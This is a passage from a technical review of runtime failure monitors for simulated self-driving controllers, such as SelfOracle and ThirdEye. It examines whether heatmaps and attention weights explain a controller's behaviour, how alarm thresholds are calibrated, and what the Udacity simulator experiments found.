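In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The heatmap was bright around a gap in the wall, which fits a popular explanation that agents learn to aim the ball through such gaps. If that were the reason, the bright area should have moved with the gap. But the brightness also depended on where the gap was. The bright area became fainter when Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall to the left and stronger when they shifted it to the right. Mirroring the ball, paddle and bricks together did not preserve the pattern either.

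In Amidar, a maze game in which the player has to avoid enemies, the heatmaps often highlighted the on-screen score as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: they froze it, made it count down from 3,000, periodically reset it to zero, or periodically replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward in each case, usually because it died early, yet the brightness of the score in the heatmap stayed close to what it had been in the unaltered game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one result was statistically significant.

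The third explanation was that the agent avoids enemies by recognising when they are close. Across 1,000 frames, enemies' brightness on the heatmap had no substantial correlation with their distance from the agent, although nearby enemies seemed brighter to the eye. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their brightness.

A monitor does not have to explain the controller's behavior, so the Breakout result is not necessarily a problem for it. The Amidar result is more serious, because performance got worse while the heatmap barely changed. The equivalent in a car would be a reflection on the windshield that makes the controller steer badly while that part of the heatmap stays as bright as usual. However, Atrey and colleagues measured brightness only in a small box around the score, so a monitor that uses the whole map might have found a change elsewhere. They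 also studied only one agent per game, and neither agent was a steering controller.

### Do attention weights explain an output?

A transformer's attention weights are part of its calculation, so they seem to show what the network uses more directly than a gradient does. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether these weights explain the network's output, mostly in studies of networks that process text.

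In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance across a variety of language tasks. They could also find very different sets of weights that led to equivalent predictions. The same can happen in a simplified driving example, where a controller steers by a weighted average of the angles indicated by two image patches, one at each lane edge. If both patches indicate 2°, the average is 2° whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9, so the strongest attention could move from one lane edge to the other without changing the steering.

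Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation. If an explanation only has to be one plausible account of a decision, the existence of another account does not refute it. They also argued that a fair test has to take the whole model into account, and proposed four:

- Give every part of the input the same weight, and see whether the model does just as well.
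- Train the model several times from different random starting values, and measure how much its attention normally varies.
- Transfer the attention weights, unchanged, to a simpler model and see whether they help it.
- Train a complete model to make the same predictions with different attention, instead of changing the weights afterwards.

Some alternatives to the learned attention weights gave similar predictions, but they did poorly when transferred to a simpler model. The learned weights therefore contained useful information that the alternatives lacked. This counters the claim that attention is arbitrary, but it does not show that a particular set of weights explains a particular output.

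Later work has not settled the matter. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention correlated well with feature importance. In experiments with people, they found that attention was still unsuitable as an explanation for increasing trust in a model. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, says the debate is unlikely to be resolved soon.

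ThirdEye uses gradients, so none of this applies to it directly. For a monitor that uses attention weights, how much the weights normally vary matters more than how explanation is defined. If they often move between equally good lane edges in ordinary driving, a score that measures change will be high even when there is no danger. The designer will then have to set a high threshold, which may miss real failures.

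### How a heatmap can mislead a monitor

Even an accurate gradient measures how sensitive the steering angle is to the input. It doesn't measure confidence, meaning how likely the angle is to be right. For example, Adebayo and colleagues point out that the gradient of a linear model, *f*(*x*) = *w* · *x*, is *w* for every input, and that SmoothGrad gives the same result. A linear controller's heatmap would therefore be the same in thick fog as on a clear road.

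The heatmap of a non-linear controller can also mislead in another way. Suppose the controller's last step is 25 × tanh(*z*), which keeps the steering angle between −25° and 25°. Every value in the heatmap is then multiplied by 25 × (1 − tanh²(*z*)), which is 25 when the car drives straight ahead (*z* = 0) but only about 0.25 when it steers at 24.9° (*z* = 3). The raw heatmap almost vanishes at that angle, whether the car is correctly rounding a hairpin or turning into a wall.

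Rescaling each map to a fixed range hides a different problem because it removes the map's overall strength. Suppose low sun makes a controller respond only a tenth as strongly to everything in the image. The rescaled heatmap would be unchanged, so none of ThirdEye's three scores would change, even though the controller had almost stopped responding to the road. Adebayo and colleagues also rescaled their maps, arguing that this would not affect how people perceive them. That argument does not apply to a monitor, because its alarm depends on the map's numerical values.

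Hedström and colleagues add that the lowest and highest values vary so much between heatmap methods that they are almost arbitrary. They recommend a scale based on the average squared value, which reduces the effect of a single extreme pixel. But if the program calculates that average separately for each map, the scaling still removes the map's overall strength. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares heatmaps with where people look. It converts each map into a probability distribution and notes that this step determines which of the map's properties survive. In a monitor, this conversion would make the heatmap average useless, because the values of every map would add up to 1. Dividing all maps by one constant, chosen from nominal driving, would preserve differences in strength.

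Some failures leave even an ideal heatmap unchanged. If a fence ran beside the road throughout the training data, a controller might learn to keep a fixed distance from the fence instead of following the lane. The car would then follow the fence where it turns away from the road at a farm entrance. The heatmap would highlight the fence, just as it did in nominal driving, so its average intensity and rate of change could stay normal and the autoencoder could reconstruct it well. A person might notice the mistake in the maps before the car reached the farm. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) describes this kind of diagnosis for attention weights, but it works only if someone knows which parts of the input the controller shouldn't rely on. A monitor trained on nominal maps lacks that information and would treat a highlighted fence as normal.

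The opposite error, a false alarm, can happen on a sharp turn. The heatmap derivative rises there because a good controller's heatmap moves with the lane edges, and the reconstruction loss may rise too if the nominal data contained few such turns. If sharp turns make up 5% of nominal windows and always have the highest scores, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm target would raise a false alarm on every sharp turn and nowhere else. It would meet its target, but drivers would soon learn to ignore it on the most demanding parts of the road.

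Attackers can also manipulate heatmaps.

### A poor explanation can be a useful signal

Heatmap monitors can be defended well against most of these objections because they don't need a correct account of what the controller is doing. Nobody looks at the maps while the car is driving. The monitor reduces each map to a number, and the alarm is useful if high numbers come before failures much more often than they occur in ordinary driving. That requires only a stable statistical link between the numbers and failures. Stocco and colleagues similarly note that people normally interpret heatmaps by eye, whereas ThirdEye uses them as measurements.

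Suppose a controller's heatmaps become speckled before 90% of its failures but in only 5% of ordinary windows. A speckled map is then 18 times as likely before a failure as in ordinary driving. If the odds of a failure were 1 to 100 before the alarm, they are 18 to 100 after it, a probability of about 15%. The monitor would be just as useful wherever the speckles appeared, even if they were all in the sky. But an engineer can't tell from the speckles which object misled the controller, and they may be nothing but noise in the gradient.

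On this view, a monitor does not have to meet the standard set by the sanity checks and the game experiments. Experiments also support this view, since ThirdEye predicted nearly all the failures of the mutants it was tested on.

It even applies to methods that fail the sanity checks. Guided BackProp might still produce unusual maps in heavy snow, because snow changes the edges in the image. But a map that doesn't depend on the controller's weights is only a filtered version of the camera image. Like SelfOracle, a monitor that used such a map could not detect that a controller was badly trained. So the yes-or-no version of the randomisation test still matters for any claim that a monitor can detect a controller's internal faults.

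The reply also means that designers need recorded failures of the controller they intend to monitor, with maps from the method and settings they intend to use. If the link is statistical, neither general arguments about what heatmaps mean nor results from another controller can establish it. Stocco and colleagues tested one controller design in one simulator, using only SmoothGrad, and they acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other driving systems, simulators or heatmap methods.

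The link also has to hold when the scene changes. In Breakout, the heatmap became bright after a tunnel formed, but Atrey and colleagues found that this association depended on the tunnel's location. Similarly, if a car on a closed track usually fails at the same bend, and that bend always changes the heatmap, high scores will precede failures even if the scores have nothing to do with the controller's difficulties. Comparing failed and successful passes through the bend would separate the two explanations, since equally high scores in both would show that the monitor is detecting the bend.

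Retraining the controller makes much of this evidence out of date. SmoothGrad's maps depend on the controller's weights, which lets the monitor detect internal faults but also means that new weights can change the range of normal scores. The designer then has to collect new nominal maps, set a new threshold and, for the reconstruction loss, retrain the autoencoder. Those steps need only nominal driving, but checking that high scores still precede failures also requires new failures, which become harder to collect as the controller improves.

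The same dependence makes the results with mutants harder to interpret. Stocco and colleagues set the threshold with the original DAVE-2 and applied it to mutants with different weights. A mutant's high score could mean that a failure was close, or only that its maps differed from the original's. Testing mutants that drive safely would help distinguish these explanations. If they also scored above the threshold, the monitor would be detecting a change of network, and a retrained controller could set off the alarm even if it drove better than the old one.

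## Setting a threshold for a target false positive rate

To turn scores into alarms, the designer must choose a threshold. SelfOracle and ThirdEye both calculate it from nominal scores alone, using a procedure meant to keep the false alarm rate at a target ε. This procedure depends on the third premise, that nominal scores in operation will resemble those the designer collected.

### Fitting a gamma distribution

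Stocco and Calzana calculate the reconstruction error of every training image and fit a gamma distribution to the results. This distribution covers only positive numbers and has a long tail towards high values. Its density is

*f*(*x*) = *β*ᵅ *x*ᵅ⁻¹ *e*⁻ᵝˣ / Γ(*α*)

Here *α* is the shape and *β* is the rate. The gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to non-integers, makes the total probability 1. The mean is *α*/*β* and the standard deviation is √*α*/*β*.

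Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the *α* and *β* that make the recorded errors most probable. If *ē* is the average error, the best values satisfy two equations:

*β* = *α* / *ē*

ln *α* − *ψ*(*α*) = ln *ē* − (average of ln *e*)

The function *ψ* is the derivative of ln Γ. The second equation cannot be solved algebraically for *α*, so the program uses Newton's method, which improves an initial guess step by step. Stocco and Calzana print the first equation inverted, as *β* = *ē*/*α*, which gives the scale (the inverse of the rate), although their density and example both use the rate.

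In the example, a variational autoencoder's errors give a shape of 15 and a rate of 392. The mean is 15/392 = 0.038 and the standard deviation is 0.0099. The threshold is the value that leaves a probability of ε above it:

| ε | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 |
| 1% | 0.065 |
| 0.1% | 0.076 |
| 0.01% | 0.086 |

Each tenfold cut in false alarms requires raising the threshold by only about 0.01, so a slight error in the estimated shape of the tail can change the false alarm rate severalfold.

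Stocco and Calzana justify the gamma distribution by assuming that the error at each pixel is roughly normal, since a sum of squared normal errors roughly follows a gamma distribution. The fitted shape parameter of 15 suggests that the pixel errors vary together. With 10,000 independent pixel errors of equal variance, the shape would be 5,000, and the score would typically vary by only 1.4% between frames. A shape of 15 corresponds to 30 such errors and a variation of 26%. Most of that variation probably comes from the scenery, which affects many pixels at once and may not produce gamma-distributed scores. The curve matches the histogram well in this example, but a histogram contains few values in the tail, where the threshold lies.

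The errors also come from the autoencoder's training images. A network usually reconstructs those slightly better than new images of the same road, which would make the threshold too low. Keeping some nominal images out of training and using them to set the threshold avoids this problem.

### Quantiles, standard deviations and conformal thresholds

The simplest way to set a threshold without fitting a curve is to use an empirical quantile, a value that a share ε of the recorded scores exceeds. Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, name the 95th percentile and the maximum as classical choices. With few scores, the false alarm rate can be well above the target. Suppose there are 20 scores and the threshold is the 19th smallest, so that one score in 20 (5%) lies above it. A new score is equally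 likely to take any of 21 ranks, and two of those are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 21, or 9.5%.

Isaku and colleagues set the threshold at the mean plus *k* standard deviations. Changing *k* makes the monitor more or less sensitive, but choosing *k* does not set a specific false positive rate, because the rate also depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores followed a normal distribution, 0.13% of them would exceed the threshold for *k* = 3. With the gamma distribution in SelfOracle's example, the threshold would be 0.068 and 0.56% of scores would exceed it. Without any assumption about the distribution, knowing the exact mean and standard deviation guarantees only that at most 1/(1 + *k*²) of scores exceed the threshold, which is 10% for *k* = 3.

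Conformal prediction guarantees a false positive rate of at most ε for any distribution of scores. The designer collects *n* nominal scores from data not used in training, sorts them in ascending order, and sets the threshold to the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 99 scores and ε = 5%, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new nominal score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and only the top five lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

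Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied this idea to simulated driving. Their monitor computes a p-value for each image, which is the share of calibration scores (the scores set aside for the threshold) that are at least as high as the image's score. If four of 99 calibration scores are that high, the p-value is about 0.04, and the image counts as an anomaly because this is below 5%. The result requires the old and new scores to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Successive frames of a drive do not meet this condition, although independent draws from one distribution would.

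*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) points out that, even under exchangeability, the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 99 independent scores and a 5% target, the true false positive rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so one designer might get 3% and another 7%. A low target ε also needs many scores, because with fewer than 1/ε − 1 of them, even the highest is too low a threshold. A 1% target needs at least 99 scores, and a 0.01% target needs at least 9,999.

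A conformal threshold does not improve the score itself. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* describes a robot monitor that is not guaranteed to detect failures, or to avoid false alarms when the robot succeeds in unfamiliar conditions. The guarantee in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) likewise covers only familiar data.

### How windows move the threshold

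Combining frames into windows changes the distribution of nominal scores, so it also changes the threshold. The table uses the same gamma distribution, a window of ten frames, and ε = 5%.

| Window rule | Threshold if the frames vary independently | Threshold if all ten frames have the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Maximum | 0.068 | 0.056 |

Real frames lie between these extremes. Averaging ten scores cancels some of the ordinary variation, so the threshold can be lower. The maximum of ten scores tends to be higher than a typical score, so it needs a higher threshold. Suppose the frames vary independently. If one frame jumps to 0.09 while the other nine stay at 0.038, the maximum triggers an alarm but the mean, at 0.043, does not. If all ten frames rise to 0.05, only the mean triggers an alarm.

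A threshold set for single frames would give too many false positives if applied to the maximum score in a window. Each frame has a 5% chance of exceeding a threshold of 0.056, so the chance that at least one of ten independent frames exceeds it is 40%. Stocco and colleagues avoid this in ThirdEye by fitting the gamma distribution to the windowed scores. They tried both rules, and the maximum gave better results for all three heatmap scores. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) therefore used only the maximum in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. But the maximum of several gamma-distributed scores does not itself follow a gamma distribution, so the fit may be less accurate in the tail.

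SelfOracle has the opposite mismatch. Stocco and Calzana describe fitting the distribution to unfiltered errors, but the monitor compares the average error over recent frames with the threshold. Averages vary less than single errors, so the monitor's false positive rate should fall below the target.

Cai and Koutsoukos also found single p-values too sensitive, so they combine several with a martingale, a running product that tends to stay low as long as the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, each p-value *p* multiplies the product by *a* × *p*ᵃ⁻¹, where *a* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *a* = 0.5, a p-value of 0.5 multiplies the product by 0.71 and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise it 125-fold, while an isolated low value soon loses its effect.

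One version of the monitor uses a variational autoencoder to generate several images similar to the input, then computes a p-value for each. This evens out the autoencoder's randomness but adds no new evidence about the road, so if an ordinary scene is hard to reconstruct, all its p-values may be low. In tests of a simulated emergency braking system with varying rain, the method gave very few false alarms and detected the unfamiliar images in less than a second.

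### How close SelfOracle came to its target

Stocco and Calzana tested the thresholds on three controllers and three tracks. For each combination, they ran one two-lap drive in nominal conditions and seven with changes in weather, lighting or both. The table shows the combined results for the variational autoencoder.

| | ε = 5% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, nominal conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |
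| False positive rate, altered conditions | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Recall, altered conditions | 77% | 56% |

The nominal rate at ε = 5% is close to the target, which Stocco and Calzana take as evidence that the gamma distribution fits. At ε = 1%, the monitor raised only a fifth of the expected false alarms. Fewer false alarms disturb the driver less, but the threshold was higher than necessary, so the monitor may have missed failures that it would have caught with a correct threshold. The fit also varied between autoencoders. At ε = 5%, the convolutional version had a nominal rate of 2.2%, and the LSTM version's rate was close to zero.

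Under the altered conditions, the false positive rate rose to more than twice the target, although these windows did not lead to a failure. The target applies only to nominal conditions, so this does not violate it. But a driver in light rain will experience the higher rate, even though the controller may handle light rain well.

Stocco and Calzana count false alarms in a way that lowers all these rates. They assume that an alarm immediately starts a recovery, so they leave out any false alarms that directly follow the first. Suppose a lap has 100 windows, and one bend pushes five consecutive windows over the threshold. The monitor is in alarm for 5% of the lap, but leaving out the last four of those windows gives one false alarm in 96 windows, a rate of about 1%.

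The effect may be large. In altered conditions, the count included 16,242 normal windows for a version of the monitor that raised no alarms, but only 8,649 for the variational autoencoder at ε = 5%. If the other 7,593 were all continuing alarms, the score was above the threshold in 53% of normal windows. That share is hard to reconcile with the monitor's AUROC of 0.92, unless Stocco and Calzana left out the same kind of windows when they calculated it. The true share is uncertain, but the 11.9% figure measures how often a new alarm starts and doesn't show how much of the drive the monitor spends in alarm.

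### Correlated frames and few laps

Maximum likelihood fitting, as Stocco and Calzana use it, assumes that the errors are independent, but at 10 to 13 frames per second, each image looks much like the one before. With 3,000 independent frames, a designer could estimate a 5% exceedance rate with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. If the score instead depended mainly on which of 20 stretches of road the car was on, those frames would contain only about 20 independent values, and the standard error would be 4.9 points. Recording at a higher frame rate or repeating the same lap in the same light would not reduce that error.

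Stocco and colleagues estimated ThirdEye's threshold from three nominal laps, one for each group of tests. A 180-second drive has 180 one-second windows, so the highest-scoring 5% is nine windows, which could all come from a single bend.

Because frames within a run are correlated, researchers who monitor robots often calibrate on whole runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes the simplest version, which records the highest score in each successful run and sets a conformal threshold on those maxima. The frames within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are independent. This method also limits the chance of any false alarm during an entire successful run, which is more useful than a limit per window. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per window and 100 independent windows, 99.4% of successful runs would contain at least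 one false alarm.

The method needs many runs and is conservative. With 19 runs and a 5% target, the threshold is the highest score across all runs, so a single odd moment determines it. For a car, 19 laps of one track would support a guarantee about the false positive rate on the next lap of that track, but not on another road.

A constant threshold also has to be high enough for the most difficult moment of a task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead uses a threshold that changes during a run, and extends shorter calibration runs to a common length by repeating their final score. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) builds a similar threshold from the average course of the nominal scores and the largest deviation from it in each run. It treats the error rate as approximate because it uses an uncorrected empirical quantile. These thresholds suit a robot arm that repeats one task from the same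 start. They don't suit a car on an open road, where events happen at different times on each drive, although on a closed track the threshold could depend on the car's position.

### Rare scores and changing conditions

A threshold depends more on unobserved scores as the target false alarm rate falls. Grewal and colleagues fitted gamma distributions to nominal simulations, one for each of three groups of tests, and tried thresholds from the 95% to the 99.999% level. The highest level allows one false alarm in 100,000 windows, but two nominal laps in their timing test produced only 11,031 images. Even if each image were scored separately, they would expect no score that high. The threshold at that level therefore depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve.

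They then report each monitor at the level that worked best in the tests, which was 95% for ThirdEye, 99% for SelfOracle and 99.9% for deep ensembles, which measure how much several separately trained controllers disagree. Choosing the level this way requires recorded failures, which the method was supposed to do without. It also makes the results somewhat better than a designer could expect on new roads, because the same failures are used both to choose the threshold and to test it.

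Even a well-estimated threshold can miss the target false positive rate when operating conditions change. Suppose a slightly dirty lens raises every error in SelfOracle's example by 10%. The share of errors above the threshold of 0.056 then rises from 5% to 11%. If errors rise by 20%, the share reaches 19%. A new camera, a different season or fresh road markings could have a similar effect, even without affecting the steering.

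Conformal thresholds don't solve this problem, because a change in conditions breaks the exchangeability they assume. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* limits its false-alarm guarantee to cases with no distribution shift. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover unfamiliar conditions, which are the ones a monitor of this kind is meant to detect.

### From percentages to alarms per hour

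An hour of driving contains 1,200 three-second windows, so a 5% false positive rate would produce 60 false alarms an hour, or one a minute on average. At the rates measured for SelfOracle in nominal driving, there would be about 55 an hour with the 5% setting and between two and three with the 1% setting. The alarms would come in clusters, so a driver might get frequent alarms for ten minutes and then few or none for an hour.

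To limit false alarms to one in 100 hours, or 120,000 windows, ε would have to be about 0.000008. For that ε, the gamma distribution in the example gives a threshold of 0.096. A conformal threshold would need at least 119,999 independent nominal windows, so the designer would have to record about 100 hours of driving even if consecutive windows were independent. The gamma fit needs less data because it assumes that the same curve continues beyond the recorded values.

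How much a driver should trust an alarm also depends on how rare failures are. Suppose one window in 10,000 precedes a failure, which is about one failure every eight hours. With 77% recall and a 4.6% false positive rate, 10,000 windows produce on average 0.77 correct alarms and 460 false ones, so about one alarm in 600 is correct. The stricter setting misses more failures, with 56% recall, but its 0.2% false positive rate produces only 20 false alarms for every 0.56 correct ones, so about one alarm in 37 is correct.

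A car on public roads should fail much less often than that. If it failed once in 1,000 hours, the stricter setting would still produce about 2,400 false alarms for each failure. These calculations favour the monitor because they combine the recall from altered conditions with the false positive rate from nominal ones. Most of the failures it predicted happened in weather that also caused more false alarms.

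An alarm that is nearly always false can still be useful if the response causes little disruption. A monitor could save the camera recording for an engineer to review, or slow the car slightly, 50 times an hour. It could not reasonably stop the car or hand control to a passenger that often, and drivers who hear a warning every minute will probably stop reacting to it.

### Using recorded failures

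A designer who has examples of failures can use them to set the threshold. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) uses conformal prediction to limit the share of missed failures instead of false alarms. With 19 recorded failures and a target of 5% missed, the alarm must sound whenever a score is at least as high as the lowest score among the 19. A new failure then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lower, provided it resembles the recorded ones.

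This limits missed failures, the more dangerous error, but leaves the false positive rate uncontrolled. If one of the 19 failures had occurred in a scene that looked ordinary, the threshold would be so low that the monitor would raise an alarm almost constantly. In the experiments in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, a worse score likewise increased false alarms but not missed failures.

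Another approach is to choose the threshold with the best F1 score on a mixture of safe and unsafe examples. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested this with 24 monitors for image classifiers and nine threats, including new kinds of object, blur and deliberate attacks. In 116 of 864 experiments, the best F1 score came from a threshold that rejected every image. This happens because unsafe examples can outnumber safe ones. If 80% of the examples are unsafe, a monitor that rejects everything is useless but still has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.89.

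Suitable examples may also be missing. Dang and colleagues point out that a monitor is mainly for unforeseen hazards, and that a designer who already has examples of a threat would normally train the network on them. The remaining threats are mostly those without examples. Their monitors checked single classifications rather than a moving car, but a driving monitor has the same problem.

### Recalibrating and retraining the monitor

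If nominal scores change, the designer can collect new ones and recalculate the threshold. This is quick and doesn't require retraining the autoencoder, but a higher threshold makes the monitor less sensitive to all anomalies, including dangerous ones. For example, a car's monitor recalibrated during a week of snow will raise fewer false alarms in snow, but it may also miss fog that scores slightly lower than the snow.

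Retraining the autoencoder is more selective because it can lower the error on particular scenes. Stocco and Tonella (2020), in *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, found that many of SelfOracle's false alarms came from ordinary scenes that were rare in the training data. Their system stores images from moments when the monitor raises an alarm but the car is driving well, then retrains the autoencoder with extra copies of them. Since an autoencoder needs no labels, nobody has to work out the correct steering angle.

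To judge whether the car is driving well, they tried two measures. One is the distance from the centre of the road, with a limit of 1.5 m. The other is MC-Dropout, the uncertainty estimate that Isaku and colleagues use for their forecasts, here applied to the steering angle. On one track, they compared the monitor before and after retraining:

| Conditions | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
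|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5.12% | 0.09% |
| Light rain | 13.48% | 1.05% |

MC-Dropout identified 98% of the nominal false alarms, and the distance measure identified 46%. But MC-Dropout took so much computing time that the car had to drive at 15 mph instead of 30.

The improvement is large, but the test was easy because the autoencoder was retrained on images from the same track it was then tested on. The result does not show that it would raise fewer false alarms on another road. The car failed twice, both times in light rain, and the monitor detected both failures before and after retraining. This is reassuring, but two failures are far too few to show that retraining did not make the monitor less sensitive.

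The reduction also depends on keeping the old threshold. Stocco and Tonella's design includes setting a new threshold after retraining, but they measured the false alarms with the old one. If the designer sets a new threshold for ε = 5%, about 5% of nominal windows should again exceed it, however good the autoencoder has become. The new threshold would be lower, though, so the monitor could detect failures that it missed before. The designer has to choose how much of the improvement to use for reducing false alarms and how much for raising recall.

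In their 2021 study on three tracks, Stocco and Tonella weighted each image by its reconstruction error instead of duplicating images, so poorly reconstructed images had more influence on retraining. With the largest code, of 16 numbers, and a loss that included the Kullback–Leibler term, the average number of likely false alarms per track fell from 149 to 11 when they selected images by MC-Dropout, and to 3 when they selected them by distance. With a code of two numbers and the same loss, weighting removed only about half of the likely false alarms or less.

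They also checked for catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns something new, by measuring how much the error changed on images the autoencoder had previously reconstructed well. For the autoencoder with a 16-number code and a plain mean squared error loss, the average change was about 40, compared with thresholds of 253 to 326 on the same scale. This measure probably overstates forgetting because it uses absolute values, which count improvements as forgetting too.

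In most versions, recall on failures in rain stayed the same or rose after retraining. But with the two-number code on one track, it fell from 36% to 28% when the distance measure was used to select the images, so the retrained monitor missed some failures that it used to predict.

Stocco and Tonella warn in their 2020 paper that a controller may drive acceptably in conditions that should still count as abnormal. The system would then treat the alarms as false and train the autoencoder to reconstruct those conditions. Suppose a car drives safely through slightly thicker fog each day, and the autoencoder learns that day's fog each night. By the end of the week, it may accurately reconstruct fog in which the controller is about to leave the road, and the monitor would give no warning.

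Stocco and Tonella recommend keeping a sample of older images, which limits forgetting but does not stop the monitor from learning to treat the fog as normal. A fixed collection of dangerous scenes would help more. The designer could reject any retrained monitor that no longer raised an alarm on them, although this would protect only against dangers already in the collection.

Another safeguard is to have a person decide which alarms were false. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) retrains a detector with expert labels after a software update changes the data. Retraining raised the detector's F1 score from 0.52 to about 0.65 on the new data and from 0.64 to 0.69 on the old data. The experimenters had injected the errors in this test, so they already knew the correct labels. With a real car, someone would have to review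 each alarm and judge, for example, whether the car got through fog safely because its controller handled the fog well or because it was lucky.

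## What the driving experiments found

Three studies tested these monitors against recorded failures in the Udacity driving simulator. In 2020, Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and Tonella introduced SelfOracle. In 2022, Stocco and colleagues compared it with ThirdEye, and in 2024, Grewal and colleagues compared both with monitors that measure the controller's uncertainty. The 2022 and 2024 studies used the same three benchmarks but ranked SelfOracle and ThirdEye in opposite order.

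### SelfOracle in rain, snow, fog and darkness

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues ran 72 two-lap simulations, one for every combination of three controllers, three tracks and eight conditions. The controllers were DAVE-2, a second convolutional network called Epoch, and Chauffeur, which steers from the 100 previous images. One condition was sunshine, as in the training data. The others were a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather.

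The weather varied between mild and severe over 60 seconds. Rain, for example, ranged from 100 to 10,000 particles a second. When the car crashed or left the road, the simulator put it back and the drive continued, so one drive could contain many failures. The table shows how well each version of SelfOracle predicted these failures at a target false positive rate of 5%. DeepRoad is an earlier tool that compares an image's features with those of the training images. Its code was not public, so Stocco, Weiss and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description.

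| Monitor | Recall | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 77.0% | 28.3% | 0.924 |
| Simple autoencoder | 72.4% | 29.8% | 0.907 |
| Deep autoencoder | 55.9% | 30.2% | 0.911 |
| LSTM | 9.8% | 31.5% | 0.915 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 3.6% | 19.4% | 0.864 |
| DeepRoad | 32.7% | 12.1% | 0.799 |

The simple autoencoder has only one hidden layer, yet it did almost as well as the variational one. The LSTM version's AUROC is also close to the best, so its scores tended to be higher before failures. It missed nine failures in ten because its threshold was too high, and it raised almost no false alarms in sunshine. A lower threshold should have brought its recall much closer to the variational autoencoder's.

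Another problem with the convolutional version was that it raised false alarms in 2.2% of normal windows in sunshine but only 0.5% in altered conditions. Bad weather and darkness therefore seem to have made high scores rarer, as one would expect if the network copied dark or foggy images well.

The variational autoencoder's recall was similar for all three controllers, at 76% for DAVE-2 and Epoch and 81% for Chauffeur. Its precision was about 33% for DAVE-2 and Epoch but only 20% for Chauffeur, even though its false positive rate was lower with Chauffeur. Chauffeur failed 121 times, compared with 196 for DAVE-2 and 209 for Epoch, so the monitor had fewer chances to raise a correct alarm.

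Across the three controllers, the variational autoencoder raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones, a precision of 28%. The false alarms came from parts of the altered drives where no failure followed, so this precision reflects how well the monitor separated dangerous moments from safe ones in similar weather. But the count leaves out false alarms that continue from one window to the next. If all 7,593 normal windows missing from the count were continuing alarms, only 4.5% of the windows in alarm would have preceded a failure.

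In the SelfOracle paper's results table, recall was 77% at the 5% false alarm setting and 56% at the 1% setting. The paper's introduction instead reports the 77% recall with a 1% false alarm rate in nominal driving.

### ThirdEye on weather and mutants

A controller can also fail in sunshine because of a fault in its training, and the 2020 experiments did not cover this case. Stocco and colleagues therefore tested ThirdEye on three benchmarks, all driven by DAVE-2 or faulty versions of it:

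- Extreme weather consists of 21 one-lap drives from the SelfOracle recordings, in which both the weather and the light differ from the training conditions.
- Moderate weather consists of 30 new drives with rain, fog or snow, each at ten intensities from 10% to 100%. The sky stays as bright as on a sunny day.
- Mutants consists of 20 drives in sunshine. A tool called DeepCrime gave each controller a realistic fault, such as wrongly labelled training data or an unsuitable learning rate. Stocco and colleagues discarded mutants that failed consistently.

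Mutants account for 66% of the 349 failures in the benchmarks, or about 230 failures in 20 laps. They average more than 11 failures per lap, while the weather drives average just over two. Failures within a lap share a controller and a track, and some may have the same cause, so the 349 failures amount to far fewer than 349 independent tests.

With a 5% target false positive rate and the maximum score in each window, ThirdEye's heatmap derivative predicted 99% of the failures, with a precision of 44% and an F3 of 85 out of 100. The F3 was also 85 for the heatmap reconstruction loss, and 83 for the heatmap average. SelfOracle predicted 86% of the failures, with a precision of 31% and an F3 of 57. These figures are averages that weight each benchmark equally.

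The window rule mattered about as much as the choice of monitor. When Stocco and colleagues used the mean score in each window instead of the maximum, the derivative's F3 fell from 85 to 61 and SelfOracle's from 57 to 39. On the mutants, SelfOracle's recall fell from 74% to 24%. The 2020 study had used the mean, so switching to the maximum helped SelfOracle considerably.

The F3 of 57 is probably too low, however. On extreme weather, SelfOracle had a precision of 23% and a recall of 87%, for which the formula gives

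10 × 0.23 × 0.87 / (9 × 0.23 + 0.87) = 0.68.

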